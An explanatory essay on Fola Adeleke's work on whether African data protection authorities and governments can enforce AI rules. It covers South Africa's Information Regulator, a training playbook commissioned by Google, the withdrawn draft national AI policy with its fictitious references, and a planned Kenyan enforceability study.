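# Fola Adeleke on African states' capacity to regulate AI and the African Union's AI strategy

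## Who Fola Adeleke is and what regulatory capacity means

Fola Adeleke is a privacy and technology lawyer who works on AI governance in Africa. He is co-founder and executive director of the Global Center on AI Governance (the Center), a research organisation with roots in South Africa. He also leads the Center's Africa programme, the African Observatory on Responsible AI (the Observatory), which does research, advises governments and trains officials. Part of this work is about what happens after a government writes a rule for AI, and whether any public body can apply it.

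Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, money, staff, technical skill and independence that a public body needs to apply rules in practice. When a body lacks capacity, an enforcement gap opens between what a law or policy requires and what the body actually investigates, orders or punishes. Like Adeleke, Plantinga (2024) has worked on this problem, observing in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* that many of the continent's AI strategies and ethics frameworks were emerging without much thought about whether governments could carry them out.

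### From human rights law to AI

Adeleke has a master's degree in law from the University of Cape Town and a doctorate in international economic law from the University of the Witwatersrand, both in South Africa. *Fola Adeleke*, a profile by Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, a fellowship programme at the London School of Economics, says that early in his career he clerked at South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, worked on human rights at the Open Democracy Advice Centre, and held research posts at Columbia and Harvard. He then became head of research at the South African Human Rights Commission, where he led its work monitoring how far the country was meeting its human rights obligations and reporting on this to United Nations bodies. In effect, he was comparing what a state had signed with what it did, which is close to the question he now works on.

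His book, *International Investment Law and Policy in Africa* (Routledge, 2018), takes a human rights approach to regulating foreign investment. It is not about AI, but its subject bears directly on how freely a government can regulate foreign companies, because investment treaties commonly let those companies take a state to arbitration over a new regulation. On the fellowship page, Adeleke also writes that beyond avoiding harm, companies should have "a positive obligation to protect people, communities and the environment."

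He has practised privacy law as well as written about it. The Org's *Fola Adeleke*, a career-directory entry and so a weak source, lists privacy posts at the technology company CGI and at Nova Scotia Health, a public institution. He lives in Canada, belongs to the Nova Scotia bar and sits on the province's human rights commission.

Adeleke and Rachel Adams, the Center's chief executive, launched the organisation in early 2024. The Observatory is older, since the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists an Observatory project report covering 2021 to 2023. According to the annual report, UNESCO appointed the Observatory's team to assess how ready nine countries in southern and eastern Africa were to govern AI. The Observatory also ran a one-week course at the University of Pretoria, whose 50 participants included data protection commissioners. Canada's International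 Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the Observatory, while Google and Meta have commissioned other work from the Center.

Adeleke seems to share the post of principal investigator at the Observatory with Rachel Adams. AI4D, the research programme through which the two governments' money comes, gives him that title on its page *Fola Adeleke*. Its page *Rachel Adams* gives Adams the same title for the second phase, "alongside Fola Adeleke".

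### What the advisory roles consisted of

MDR Strategy's *Dr. Fola Adeleke*, a biography for a Toronto conference in February 2026, credits him with advisory work that "has shaped" the AI strategies of South Africa and Nigeria and a study of AI by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which promotes and monitors rights under the African Charter. "Shaped" is vague, and his roles in the three projects were quite different.

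South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, formed a working group on a national AI strategy. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, the group included Adams, Adeleke and their colleague Mark Gaffley. Adeleke chairs its workstream on trust and regulation. Chiwewe and Marivate (2025) explain in *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* that the National Advisory Council on Innovation started the project and that the CSIR's task is to develop recommendations for a strategy. In 2026, South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft AI policy over fictitious references, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). That draft came from a different part of government, and the Center does not list a part in drafting it among Adeleke's appointments.

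Adeleke's role in Nigeria's AI strategy is harder to establish. The Center's report says he was on a committee that the communications minister set up to develop the strategy. BusinessDay describes a team of policymakers, industry experts, researchers and startups, also set up by the minister, which developed the strategy at a four-day workshop in April 2024. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) from NITDA, Nigeria's information technology agency, lists Adeleke as number 70 of 151 people under the heading of stakeholder consultation and contributors. These accounts are compatible, but the list does not separate those who drafted the strategy from those who commented on it, so it supports only the claim that he contributed. Adeleke also gave a training session for NITDA's policy analysts in 2024.

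Adeleke was an expert reviewer of a draft study for the African Commission. He and Adams attended the validation meeting in Nairobi in May 2024, which the Commission announced in *ACHPR Focal Point on the Study* (2024), and Adeleke gave further comments at another meeting that October. Two commissioners led the study, and the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria gave technical support, as the Centre explains in *Have your say*.

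The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) is often mentioned alongside these three texts. The Center describes Adams as the strategy's co-lead drafter, and she is listed in the acknowledgements. Adeleke's documented involvement came later, at a three-day workshop in November 2024 on how to put the strategy into practice.

### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is easier to discuss if it is divided into parts. The six parts below are meant to help interpret the evidence, and the list is not Adeleke's.

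The first is a legal mandate, meaning a statute that gives the regulator power to demand documents, open an investigation, order a change and impose a penalty. The next two, budget and staff, are separate problems because a regulator may have money for posts it cannot fill, or approved posts and no money. Technical skill is the ability to examine an AI system, or at least to judge whether a company's account of it is credible. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, told a panel that most African governments lack both comprehensive AI policies and the technical talent to implement them. His remark, reported in Digital Watch's session summary *Toward Collective Action*, is an informed official's impression rather than a count.

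Independence means that neither a minister nor a company can decide what the regulator investigates. It also depends on who writes the rules in the first place. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that AI frameworks organised around "development", including the African Union's, have no real criteria for regulating anything, and that this allows the companies subject to them to co-write them. The contributor list for Nigeria's AI strategy gives some idea of what that might look like. More than twenty of the 151 people on it work for Amazon, Google, Huawei, Meta or Microsoft, while only one works for the Nigerian data protection authority, which would have to enforce rules on personal data. The count doesn't measure influence, and a government would be foolish to write an AI strategy without talking to the firms that build the systems.

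The last component is power over foreign companies. A regulator can order a company to do something, but may be unable to enforce the order if the company has no office, staff or assets in the country. Help from regulators abroad can partly make up for this. That is one reason why it matters that countries' rules are interoperable, meaning compatible enough for organisations and regulators to work across borders without identical laws.

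A hypothetical case shows how a regulator can have the first component and none of the rest. Suppose a data protection law entitles people to an explanation when software refuses them a loan. A customer complains, and the authority has clear power to demand an explanation. But it has only eight staff to handle every privacy complaint in the country, none of whom has ever examined a credit-scoring model, and its budget ran out in the third quarter. The ministry that controls its funding has a contract with the lender. The lender runs the model from another continent and has no local office. The authority sends its demand, receives two pages of generalities that it cannot check, and closes the file.

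More legal power would not have helped this authority, and training alone would not have helped much, because a staff member who could analyse the model would still need the company to hand it over. Most proposals to "build capacity" address only one or two of the six.

### Three levels, and two kinds of text

African AI governance happens at three levels, from regulators up to national governments and then the African Union. The regulator most relevant to AI is usually the data protection authority (DPA), the public body that supervises how organisations handle personal data, since most AI systems that affect individuals use such data. South Africa's DPA is the Information Regulator, which also enforces the country's access-to-information law. National governments propose laws, set budgets and publish AI strategies. The African Union has 55 member states, and its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD,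 helps them carry out continental plans.

The texts produced at these levels differ in legal force. In the Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?*, Rachel Adams uses "governance" to cover laws, strategies, policies, white papers and companies' own ethical principles, and keeps "regulation" for legal instruments that follow from binding law. A company that breaks a data protection statute can face an investigation, an order or a fine, but it faces none of these for ignoring a national AI strategy, which sets out a government's aims and planned measures and usually has no legal force. A strategy may promise a law, a budget or a new agency, but a regulator has nothing new to enforce until those arrive. Nigeria is partway between strategy and law. Its strategy contains proposals for governing AI, which Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* treats as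 one step in a longer series of attempts to regulate the technology.

The same difference exists at the continental level. The Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is non-binding. *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* (Asiegbu and Okolo, 2024) describes the Malabo Convention as a legal framework for data protection. The convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it, but a treaty still needs a national law and a national regulator before it can be applied to companies.

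Much of the new writing about AI consists of strategies from governments and the African Union, while enforcement falls to regulators who mostly rely on older, more general laws. An enforcement gap can therefore arise either because there is no binding rule or because the regulator cannot apply the rule that exists.

### Whose views are these?

Adeleke's own views on these questions are hard to identify because much of the work published under his name is co-authored, and a good deal of what people associate with him comes from the Center as an institution.

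The few texts that Adeleke signed alone are the best evidence of his own view. The longest, the 2018 book, is about investment. On AI, the first annual report of the Global Center on AI Governance lists two short articles from 2024, "What Does it Look Like to Develop AI Policies in Africa" and "AI and International Trade". In the most recent text, his closing message in the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), he announces a study of "the feasibility of enforceable AI laws in Africa", with Kenya as the case study. The Kenyan research centre CIPIT is a partner, and the study has German development funding. He also promises a report on how well national AI strategies turn their stated priorities into commitments that governments are ready to implement. He writes as a director setting out a year's programme and reports no findings. The message is therefore good evidence of which questions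 he thinks are worth asking, and it suggests that in 2026 he regarded the enforceability of African AI laws as an open question.

Co-authored texts come next, and their weight depends a good deal on how many authors they have. The main one on regulation, *Responsible AI Governance in Africa* (Adeleke and Akinwale, 2024), explores outcomes-based regulation, in which the state defines the result it wants and the regulated institutions help design the means of reaching it. Adeleke is the first author, and it is fair to treat the argument as one he holds, though not to attribute any single sentence to him. He also wrote with one colleague on the African Union's model law for startups and with two on labour protections. A training playbook for DPAs, from July 2025, has a longer list of authors. The Center's landscape study of AI in Africa, which Meta commissioned, has nine, and the first edition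 of its Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of 138 countries and jurisdictions, has seven. Adeleke's name on a report with that many authors shows that he was willing to stand behind the whole, but gives little evidence of which arguments were his.

Documents from the organizations Adeleke leads are the weakest evidence of his own views. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, for example, calls for interoperability to reduce friction between national and regional approaches. This is the Center's position. As its executive director, Adeleke presumably does not object to it, but that is an inference from his job, not something he said.

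The distinction matters most where the Center has written about this report's subject. Selamawit Engida Abdella and Ayantola Alayande wrote its article asking whether African countries are putting the cart before the horse in their race to write AI strategies. Alayande and Adams wrote its piece on what should follow the Continental AI Strategy. For the Atlantic Council's report on technology policy and democracy in five African countries, the Global Center on AI Governance names three authors and lists Adeleke separately as a contributor.

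## Preparing data protection authorities to oversee AI

Adeleke's most practical work on enforcement is the "Training Playbook for Data Protection Authorities", which the Global Center on AI Governance published in July 2025 as a pilot for South Africa's Information Regulator. The Center lists Selamawit Engida Abdella as first author, followed by Adeleke, Ayantola Alayande and others. The Center has also trained the Regulator's staff in person, and Adeleke's colleague Mark Gaffley opened a session in Johannesburg.

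Training data protection authorities to oversee AI makes sense only if they will be the ones overseeing it. In Africa today they mostly are, although they were not designed for that role.

### Why data protection law became the usual tool

In most African states, data protection law is the only binding domestic law that deals with automated decisions. Governments mostly passed it for other reasons. Pollicy (2025) points to the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt European Union rules as their own standard. It counts more than 20 African countries that have passed or started drafting data protection laws since the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Policymakers also worried that doing nothing would deter foreign investors and hold back trade in digital services, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026).

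The European template includes a rule on automated decisions, so countries that copied it had some AI regulation before most of them had an AI policy. Of 39 African countries with data protection laws, 35 recognise a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, and 32 make fairness a principle of data processing, according to *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The GDPR does not explain every case, since South Africa passed its Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) in 2013, before the GDPR existed and after seven years of development, as Leipsig notes in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*.

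The arrangement will probably last. Cenfri points out that the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area now obliges states to adopt or keep a general data protection law. Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026) summarises a webinar at which Pansy Tlakula, chairperson of South Africa's Regulator, argued that POPIA should remain the legal foundation of AI regulation, with AI-specific rules added to it. She is defending her own authority's statute, but POPIA already has a rule on automated decisions and a regulator to apply it.

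Data protection law covers any AI system that uses information about identifiable people, and it is strictest where software alone makes a decision with serious effects. It does little to regulate systems that use no personal data, such as one that forecasts harvests from satellite images, even if the forecasts are badly wrong. It is also poorly suited to harms that fall on groups, because a system built around individual complaints doesn't naturally compare many people's cases. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) describes an audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. At one Nigerian lender, the approval rate for women was 23% lower, although women had a 17% better repayment record. A woman whom that lender refused could not have detected this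 from her own file, since the pattern appears only when somebody compares many applications.

### How many authorities, and how many people

Sources disagree on how many African countries have a data protection law. The IAPP article gives 39, a figure that dates from April 2024 or later, judging by the events the article mentions. *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (Okolo, 2024) gives 38 of the African Union's 55 member states as of November 2024. The Center's projects page gives "over 35". The differences are small and probably have mundane causes, such as whether to count a law that parliament has passed but the government has not yet brought into force.

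The number of authorities is less certain. The IAPP article counts 33 countries that have "established or designated" one, which leaves at least six with a law but no authority to apply it. That figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of authorities working at the time, because a government can designate an authority without opening an office. Lesotho has had a data protection act since 2011 but, according to Cenfri, had still not appointed its commission in March 2026. The count also depends on when it was made, since Togo launched its authority only on 28 March 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2025).

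Cenfri calls South Africa's Information Regulator one of the best-resourced authorities on the continent, so its figures give an idea of the upper end of capacity. According to the Information Regulator's *2025/2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025), its first members started work with copies of the Act and access to a boardroom. Eight years later it had 112 people to enforce two laws, on privacy and on access to information, in a country with more than two million registered private bodies. It received 1,727 reports of security breaches in 2024/25 and expected close to 2,500 the following year. In response, the regulator plans to reorganise its units so that skilled staff from the data protection and IT divisions work more closely together, which is sensible but does not increase the number of staff.

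The Regulator's chief executive, Mosalanyane Mosala, said in March 2025 that it faced budget constraints but would try to expand its staff (Malinga, 2025). In his statement in the annual plan, he promises recruitment but gives no figure for its funding. According to Cenfri, the Regulator has also reported being unable to retain skilled staff. This is a particular worry for AI work because people who can examine a credit model can usually earn more building one. In April 2026 Parliament was still shortlisting candidates for two vacancies among the Regulator's members, according to the South African Government's *Parliament shortlists candidates for vacancies at Information Regulator*.

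Other authorities face worse problems. The IAPP article mentions a lawsuit against Nigeria's government for failing to fund its authority, a complaint from the Mauritian authority about a budget cut, and a Kenyan report that low funding and staffing were affecting the regulator's independence. Slides on Mauritius for ID4Africa, a forum on digital identity, list a shortage of specialised technical units and difficulty applying sanctions among the problems authorities still had in 2026.

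### What the authorities have enforced

African authorities have nevertheless used ordinary data protection law against AI in several cases described in the IAPP article. Morocco imposed a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020. In 2023, Senegal's authority refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The same year, Kenya's authority suspended Worldcoin, a project that was scanning people's irises for a digital identity scheme. Regulators can also penalize large companies. Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of WhatsApp users' data, after an investigation with the national data protection authority, and a tribunal upheld the fine the next year.

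All three AI cases, however, concern biometrics, where much of the harm lies in collecting the data. An authority can stop people from scanning faces or irises without examining how a model works. The cases are good evidence of legal power and some political courage, but very little evidence of whether an authority could examine a system that makes decisions.

South Africa's record is thinner. Truter, in *Global Data Privacy Guide*, counts several enforcement notices, a couple of administrative fines and very few court decisions. One of the fines, R200,000 against FT Rams Consulting, was for breaking the rules on direct marketing. *Information Regulator*, a running account by the law firm Michalsons, dates the first enforcement notice of 2026 to 22 May. Under POPIA, the Regulator generally cannot fine a company for mishandling data unless the company has ignored an enforcement notice. This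 partly explains the low number of fines, which is therefore weaker evidence of a passive regulator than it looks. Burger-Smidt (2026), in *South Africa's Information Regulator*, reads the latest published plans as a sign of stricter enforcement.

### A hypothetical complaint about a refused loan

An example with an invented complainant and real South African law helps show what an authority needs. Naledi runs a small catering business and applies for a loan through an app, which turns her down in under a minute. The lender is a South African company that rents its scoring model from a firm abroad.

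Section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions that rest solely on automated profiling and have legal consequences for a person or affect them substantially. Creditworthiness is one of the Act's examples. Naledi complains in writing to the Information Regulator, which has the power to receive and investigate complaints. This stage requires legal skill, because somebody has to recognise that "the app turned me down" is a section 71 matter and not a dispute about interest rates, which would belong elsewhere.

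The lender replies that an employee reviews every refusal. If that is true, the decision was not solely automated and section 71 does not apply. The Regulator can demand the records, but its investigator has to know what to look for in them. For example, if one employee confirmed 900 refusals in an afternoon and reversed none, the review was a formality. An investigator needs persistence and some arithmetic to find this, but doesn't need to understand machine learning.

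The lender then relies on an exception in the Act, which allows automated decisions connected with a contract if the company lets the person make representations and gives her enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. The lender sends Naledi a page that mentions "income stability and behavioural factors", and the investigator must judge whether that is enough. The Legal Quorum cites a finding by the researchers Davis and Trott that the Regulator had issued neither guidelines on section 71 nor codes of conduct to put it into practice. Unless that has changed, the investigator has to set the standard without the Regulator's guidance, which requires understanding how a scoring model works and what a useful explanation of one would contain.

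Suppose the investigator also suspects that the model lowers women's scores. The Regulator can assess the lender's data processing, and the OECD summary of the Act lists warrants among the Regulator's powers if the lender resists. The case would also need a statistician, who might submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex or a proxy for it, such as shopping history. The model is on the vendor's servers abroad. Under the Act, the lender remains responsible for what its supplier does with the data, but it may not have the right to inspect the model, in which case the Regulator would depend on a foreign authority's willingness to help.

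At the end the Regulator can try to settle the dispute, or refer it to its Enforcement Committee and issue an enforcement notice. Drafting the notice takes skill, because an order that nobody can check, such as "treat applicants fairly", is useless. The notice could instead require the lender to name the factors that counted most against Naledi, and to have an employee with authority to approve the loan decide again within 30 days. The lender can appeal to the High Court, where the judge may be new to the subject. In 2023 Tlakula put the judiciary at the top of her list of people who needed training on POPIA (Mzekandaba, 2023, *Judiciary requires skills to enforce POPIA, says InfoReg*). Ignoring the notice is an offence, with a fine of up to R10 million.

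If everything goes well, Naledi gets an explanation and a fresh decision, but not necessarily the loan. The next woman who applies does not benefit unless the notice also covers the model.

### What the playbook can fix

According to the Center's annual report, the training materials cover AI accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and evaluation, and dispute resolution. The report doesn't link these subjects to particular shortages, so the links drawn here are an interpretation.

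Accountability concerns who is responsible for a decision when one company built the model and another deploys it. Naledi's case depends on this question, and training can plausibly help, because the shortage here is of technical and legal understanding. Impact assessments help with shortages of both skill and staff. They require a company to set out before launch what data a system will use, whom it might harm and what the company has done about it. The company does most of the work, and an official can read ten assessments in the time it takes to investigate one complaint. But the official still has to be able to tell whether an assessment was done seriously or only for show.

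"Monitoring and evaluation" could mean checking that companies obey orders or measuring the authority's own performance. Either would help an authority that must ask Parliament for money. Dispute resolution helps when an authority lacks power over foreign companies, since it may still persuade a multinational to change a model that it cannot force the company to hand over.

None of the four subjects provides posts, budget or independence. Training may even worsen retention if newly trained staff leave for the private sector. Still, the Regulator's own people recognise a shortage of skills. In a January 2026 interview with Ndlovu (2026), *Popia is strong, Paia needs reform, says Information Regulator*, Mukelani Dimba, one of the Regulator's executives, argued that the work must combine legal and technical expertise. It is not known whether the playbook has supplied any of that expertise. The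 annual report describes what the Center designed and hopes for but gives no results, and no evaluation of the pilot has come to light. A useful evaluation would compare how staff handled complaints like Naledi's before and after the training.

### Google, Meta and the Center

Google commissioned the toolkit and playbook from the Center as part of a series of projects in 2025, according to the annual report. The series also included model frameworks for regulatory sandboxes and for cross-border cooperation between authorities. Meta commissioned a different report. It also supported the Pretoria course that data protection commissioners attended in 2024, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Our Projects*. Ololade Shyllon, who leads Meta's privacy advocacy in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey, sits on the Center's international advisory board.

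Google and Meta are among the companies that African authorities are most likely to investigate, so it is worrying that one of them paid for the investigators' training. According to the projects page, the toolkit will help authorities resolve disputes, "especially with multinational companies", and promote responsible AI "without adversarial approaches". A multinational would naturally prefer regulators who negotiate. The page credits Meta for the Pretoria course but does not mention Google in its entry on the toolkit.

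These facts can also be read innocently. POPIA requires the Regulator to attempt to resolve complaints through dispute resolution, and a body with 112 staff would be foolish to litigate every case. Shyllon is also a human rights lawyer who led work on information rights standards for the African Union, so there are good reasons to want her advice. The advisory board is separate from the board of directors, on which Adeleke and Adams sit. The facts show a conflict of interest that readers of the playbook ought to know about, but they don't show that Google wrote or softened any of it.

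The Center discloses the commission in its annual report. The agreement behind it would be more useful, particularly any terms on who chose the four subjects and whether Google saw drafts, but the report's entry on the Google work covers neither. Adams describes the Center as "independent" in the same report, but that claim is about the whole institution and doesn't address this concern. Adeleke's signed message mentions Google only as a partner in a planned series of events on South Africa's AI policy and does not discuss the conflict.

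### Sharing the load with sector regulators

Cenfri questions whether so much of this work should fall to data protection authorities. It argues that sector regulators often have the missing expertise, especially financial regulators, which were handling customer data long before there were general privacy laws. Sector regulators could write and enforce detailed rules under the data protection authority's supervision, or draft guidance jointly with it. Britain's financial and data protection regulators already do something similar, with written agreements on who does what.

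This would ease the two hardest steps in Naledi's case, at least if her lender needs a licence. A financial supervisor can ask to see a scoring model during a routine inspection, and a lender that might lose its licence has a strong reason to make its vendor cooperate.

The South African precedent that Cenfri offers is less encouraging. The Regulator has issued codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus, but industry associations drafted both, as Cenfri acknowledges. This matters especially for automated decisions, because section 71 does not apply where a code specifies "appropriate measures" to protect people, so whoever drafts the code is in effect drafting the exemption. Sector regulators also have their own priorities, and part of Cenfri's case for them is that they would leave more room for innovation. Some uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, may have no obvious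 sector regulator.

The financial supervisor looks well suited to working with the Information Regulator but not to replacing it, and somebody would still have to divide the work between them. Werksmans, a South African law firm, saw a risk of fragmentation in the country's draft AI policy, which involved the communications ministry, the telecoms regulator, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission and the Reserve Bank, among others. Without a clear rule for passing complaints between these bodies, Naledi would first have to find out which one to write to.

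## Turning national AI strategies into enforceable rules

National governments must decide who should handle a complaint like Naledi's, because no regulator can settle that alone. Governments now tend to announce such plans in an AI strategy. Adeleke promises a study of these strategies in his signed message for the Global Center on AI Governance, and the Observatory will publish it. The study examines which priorities African governments share, whether the commitments in their strategies are "implementation ready", and how much the strategies emphasize equity.

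The message describes the method only briefly. The researchers will draw the dominant themes from the strategy texts, which suits the question about priorities. Adeleke does not define "implementation ready", but a reasonable test is whether each promise comes with a responsible body, a legal power, a deadline and funding. A strategy can pass that test and still produce nothing, so the texts can show that a commitment is weak but not that it will be carried out.

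### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa is a good test case for Adeleke's questions. On 10 April 2026 the government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment until 10 June. It would be unfair to judge the draft as a finished law. According to an explanatory note, it is a "work-in-progress", and officials deliberately left some of the wording open so that industry and experts could help define the terms.

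The department wanted seven new bodies. An AI Regulatory Authority would audit systems, issue certificates and monitor compliance, while an AI Ombudsperson would hear from people challenging automated decisions. A National AI Commission would coordinate policy, an AI Ethics Board would "enforce ethical governance", and a safety institute would write guidelines. An insurance "superfund", modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund, would compensate people harmed by AI when liability was hard to determine. An AI-powered monitoring centre was meant to make public services more efficient.

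Several of these jobs overlap. The department would "oversee AI regulatory compliance", which is also the Authority's main task. The Authority would audit systems for fairness, and the Human Rights Commission would address bias in them. One section mentions an AI Regulatory Authority and the next an AI Regulatory Council, and it is unclear whether they are the same body. The department also left open whether the Ethics Board would be a company under government influence or a more independent one with partial public funding. This choice matters because the board might have to rule against a ministry.

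The proposed duties are more promising. Anyone using AI for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring, law enforcement or healthcare would have to provide "sufficiently explainable" outputs and name an official or entity accountable for the system. People affected by an automated decision would receive a plain-language notice and could challenge the decision, and foreign providers would have to meet local accountability standards. Under these duties, Naledi would have known from the start that software had turned her down, and she could have written to an ombudsperson.

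All of this depended on rules that did not yet exist. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists questions the draft left unanswered, including how much explanation is "sufficient", what an audit must cover, how companies in the supply chain share responsibility and what penalties apply. The draft would have repeated the problem with section 71 of POPIA, which left the investigator in Naledi's case to work out what an adequate explanation contains.

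The draft was weakest on funding. Its paragraph on financial resources covers data centres, supercomputing, startup support, research grants and tax breaks, but not the oversight bodies. According to the timetable, the department planned to begin designing those bodies and "secure funding" during 2026/27. It meant to bring in the rules for high-risk uses in the same year, so companies might have had to obey them before a regulator was funded. DLA Piper presumes that the taxpayer would pay for the superfund, and asks on what basis when public finances are already strained.

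The deadlines were not credible either. In the first stage, the department planned to finalise the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks during the 2025/26 financial year. That year ended in March 2026, before the draft policy appeared.

The draft's priorities are unclear. The department set out four approaches, built around ethics, flexible regulation, economic growth and alignment with global standards, described the drawbacks of each, and concluded that a combination of all four would be ideal. One passage recommends partnerships with international cloud providers, but the bullet point below it gives "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure puts South African data at risk. A report that Meta commissioned from the Global Center on AI Governance distinguishes security-driven, innovation-led, rights-based and developmental approaches to national strategy, and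 the South African draft would fit at least three of them.

The draft has more substance on equity. It calls for gender and human rights impact assessments, translation tools for all 12 official languages, and fair pay for South Africans who do AI work for foreign employers. Officials were to monitor the benefits reaching marginalised communities, though the section on monitoring sets no target for this. An ombudsperson may help poorer people less than it seems, because the office depends on complaints. Leah Junck and Imani Maliti, researchers at the Center, studied what South Africans know about AI using a nationally representative survey with 3,095 interviews. Around two-thirds of respondents had a very limited grasp of what the term means. Few of them are likely to complain about an algorithm unless somebody tells them one was involved, so the plain-language notice is the more important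 of the two protections.

### The withdrawal and the redraft

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew South Africa's draft AI policy on 26 April, after 16 days. According to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), the news outlet News24 had discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". DLA Piper says at least 10% of the academic references were invented. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes Malatsi as calling the failure "not a mere technical issue".

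The formal withdrawal took longer. *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (SAnews, 2026) reports that Cabinet approved it in early June. The notice in the government gazette is dated 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments, so anyone who relied on the gazette alone would not have known during the 60-day comment period that the minister had already disowned the document.

The most likely explanation for the references is that somebody used an AI tool to help write the draft and nobody checked its output. The headline of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) comes from Malatsi's own account. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi has also insisted he gave the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. Both statements can be true, since a minister can comment at length on a policy's content without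 checking its sources.

The false references are better evidence about the government's capacity than about its proposals, since the merits of an ombudsperson, for example, don't depend on the bibliography. Someone could have checked the 67 entries in the reference list with a search engine in perhaps an afternoon, yet the draft passed through the department and Cabinet without anyone catching the problem. The government was proposing to audit companies' AI systems, which also involves checking whether written claims are true, but with much harder material. The comparison is limited because different people would have done the audits.

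Malatsi has committed to putting a new draft before Cabinet by the end of March 2027. Under the old timetable, the rules for high-risk AI would have been in force by then. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, the drafting team had a deadline of 30 November 2026, and the public can comment only after the text has gone to Cabinet.

In late November, the officials rewriting South Africa's AI policy told MPs on a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). The committee was also weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Its chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, had argued in July that countries should treat governance as a strategic advantage rather than a constraint on innovation (Mzekandaba, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’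 regulatory regime*, 2026).

### Adeleke's connection to the South African texts

The draft's reference list includes submissions from the Information Regulator, Microsoft, Huawei and others on an earlier framework, but names neither Adeleke nor the Center. It also includes recommendations for a national AI strategy from the National Advisory Council on Innovation, which started the project that Adeleke's working group at the CSIR advises. Some of the group's ideas may have reached the draft that way, but a citation doesn't show that the group helped write it, and this bibliography in particular is weak evidence.

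The strategy and the policy are easy to confuse. Adeleke writes in his message that the Center will keep working closely with the South African government on its "national AI strategy" and will host events with Google on the priorities for the "national AI policy". He does not discuss the draft or its withdrawal in the message.

The Center's annual report also lists South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation among its funders. The innovation council's recommendations came out under that department's name. The list does not include the purpose of the funding, which may present no problem. But because the Center plans to assess the quality of African strategies, it should explain its financial ties to a government whose strategy it is helping to develop.

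### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Center also assesses governments through its Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how far countries' use, development and governance of AI respect human rights. The Center revised its measurement framework for the second edition, scheduled for July 2026, after consulting experts in each region. It then recruited researchers through an open call that drew more than 1,000 applicants. Starting in September 2025, more than 150 researchers collected and validated information country by country, producing over 100,000 data points. They were also trained on the indicators for gender equality, children's rights and the rights of people with disabilities.

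This is much broader evidence than strategy texts alone can provide, and the Center's plan to release all of it as open data would let outsiders check the results. But the number of data points doesn't show how well the index measures enforcement. A country could have admirable rules and a regulator that has never opened an investigation, and the index is useful here only to the extent that it distinguishes such a country from one that enforces its rules. Any such comparison can also become outdated quickly, as South Africa published and abandoned a national policy within a month.

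Because the Center publishes the index, a low score for African governments would not independently support what Adeleke or his colleagues argue elsewhere. The Center says more than 30 publications cited the index in 2025/26, including work from the OECD and the Brookings Institution. Those citations show that people find the index useful, but not that anyone has checked its scores.

### Testing enforceability in Kenya

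Adeleke's planned study of Kenya with Strathmore University's CIPIT addresses enforcement more directly. The partners will ask whether enforceable AI laws are feasible and look for gaps and opportunities in regional regulatory frameworks. They then plan to produce a toolkit to help African policymakers design and implement such laws. The Center already runs the secretariat of a network of African and Asian AI policymakers that includes Kenyan officials and GIZ, the German agency funding the study, so the toolkit should at least reach people who could use it.

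Kenya is a sensible choice for studying a regulator that has some legal power and is willing to use it but has little money. Its data protection authority was willing to suspend Worldcoin in 2023, yet low funding and staffing have reportedly affected its independence. The study would be most useful if it followed complaints through the system and recorded where each one stalled, and whether the cause was a lack of legal power, investigators or company cooperation. Interviewing officials about their needs would be easier to arrange but less informative, because officials generally say they need more staff.

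The plan has two problems. Kenya's experience won't transfer easily to a country with no working authority, and the partners have promised a toolkit for writing enforceable AI laws before finding out whether such laws are feasible. If the study finds that they are feasible only with a regulator three times the size, that finding should appear on the toolkit's first page, though it may disappoint a funder expecting a practical guide to legislation. More optimistically, the study may identify the conditions under which a law can work, and the toolkit may help governments meet them.

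### Laws first or institutions first

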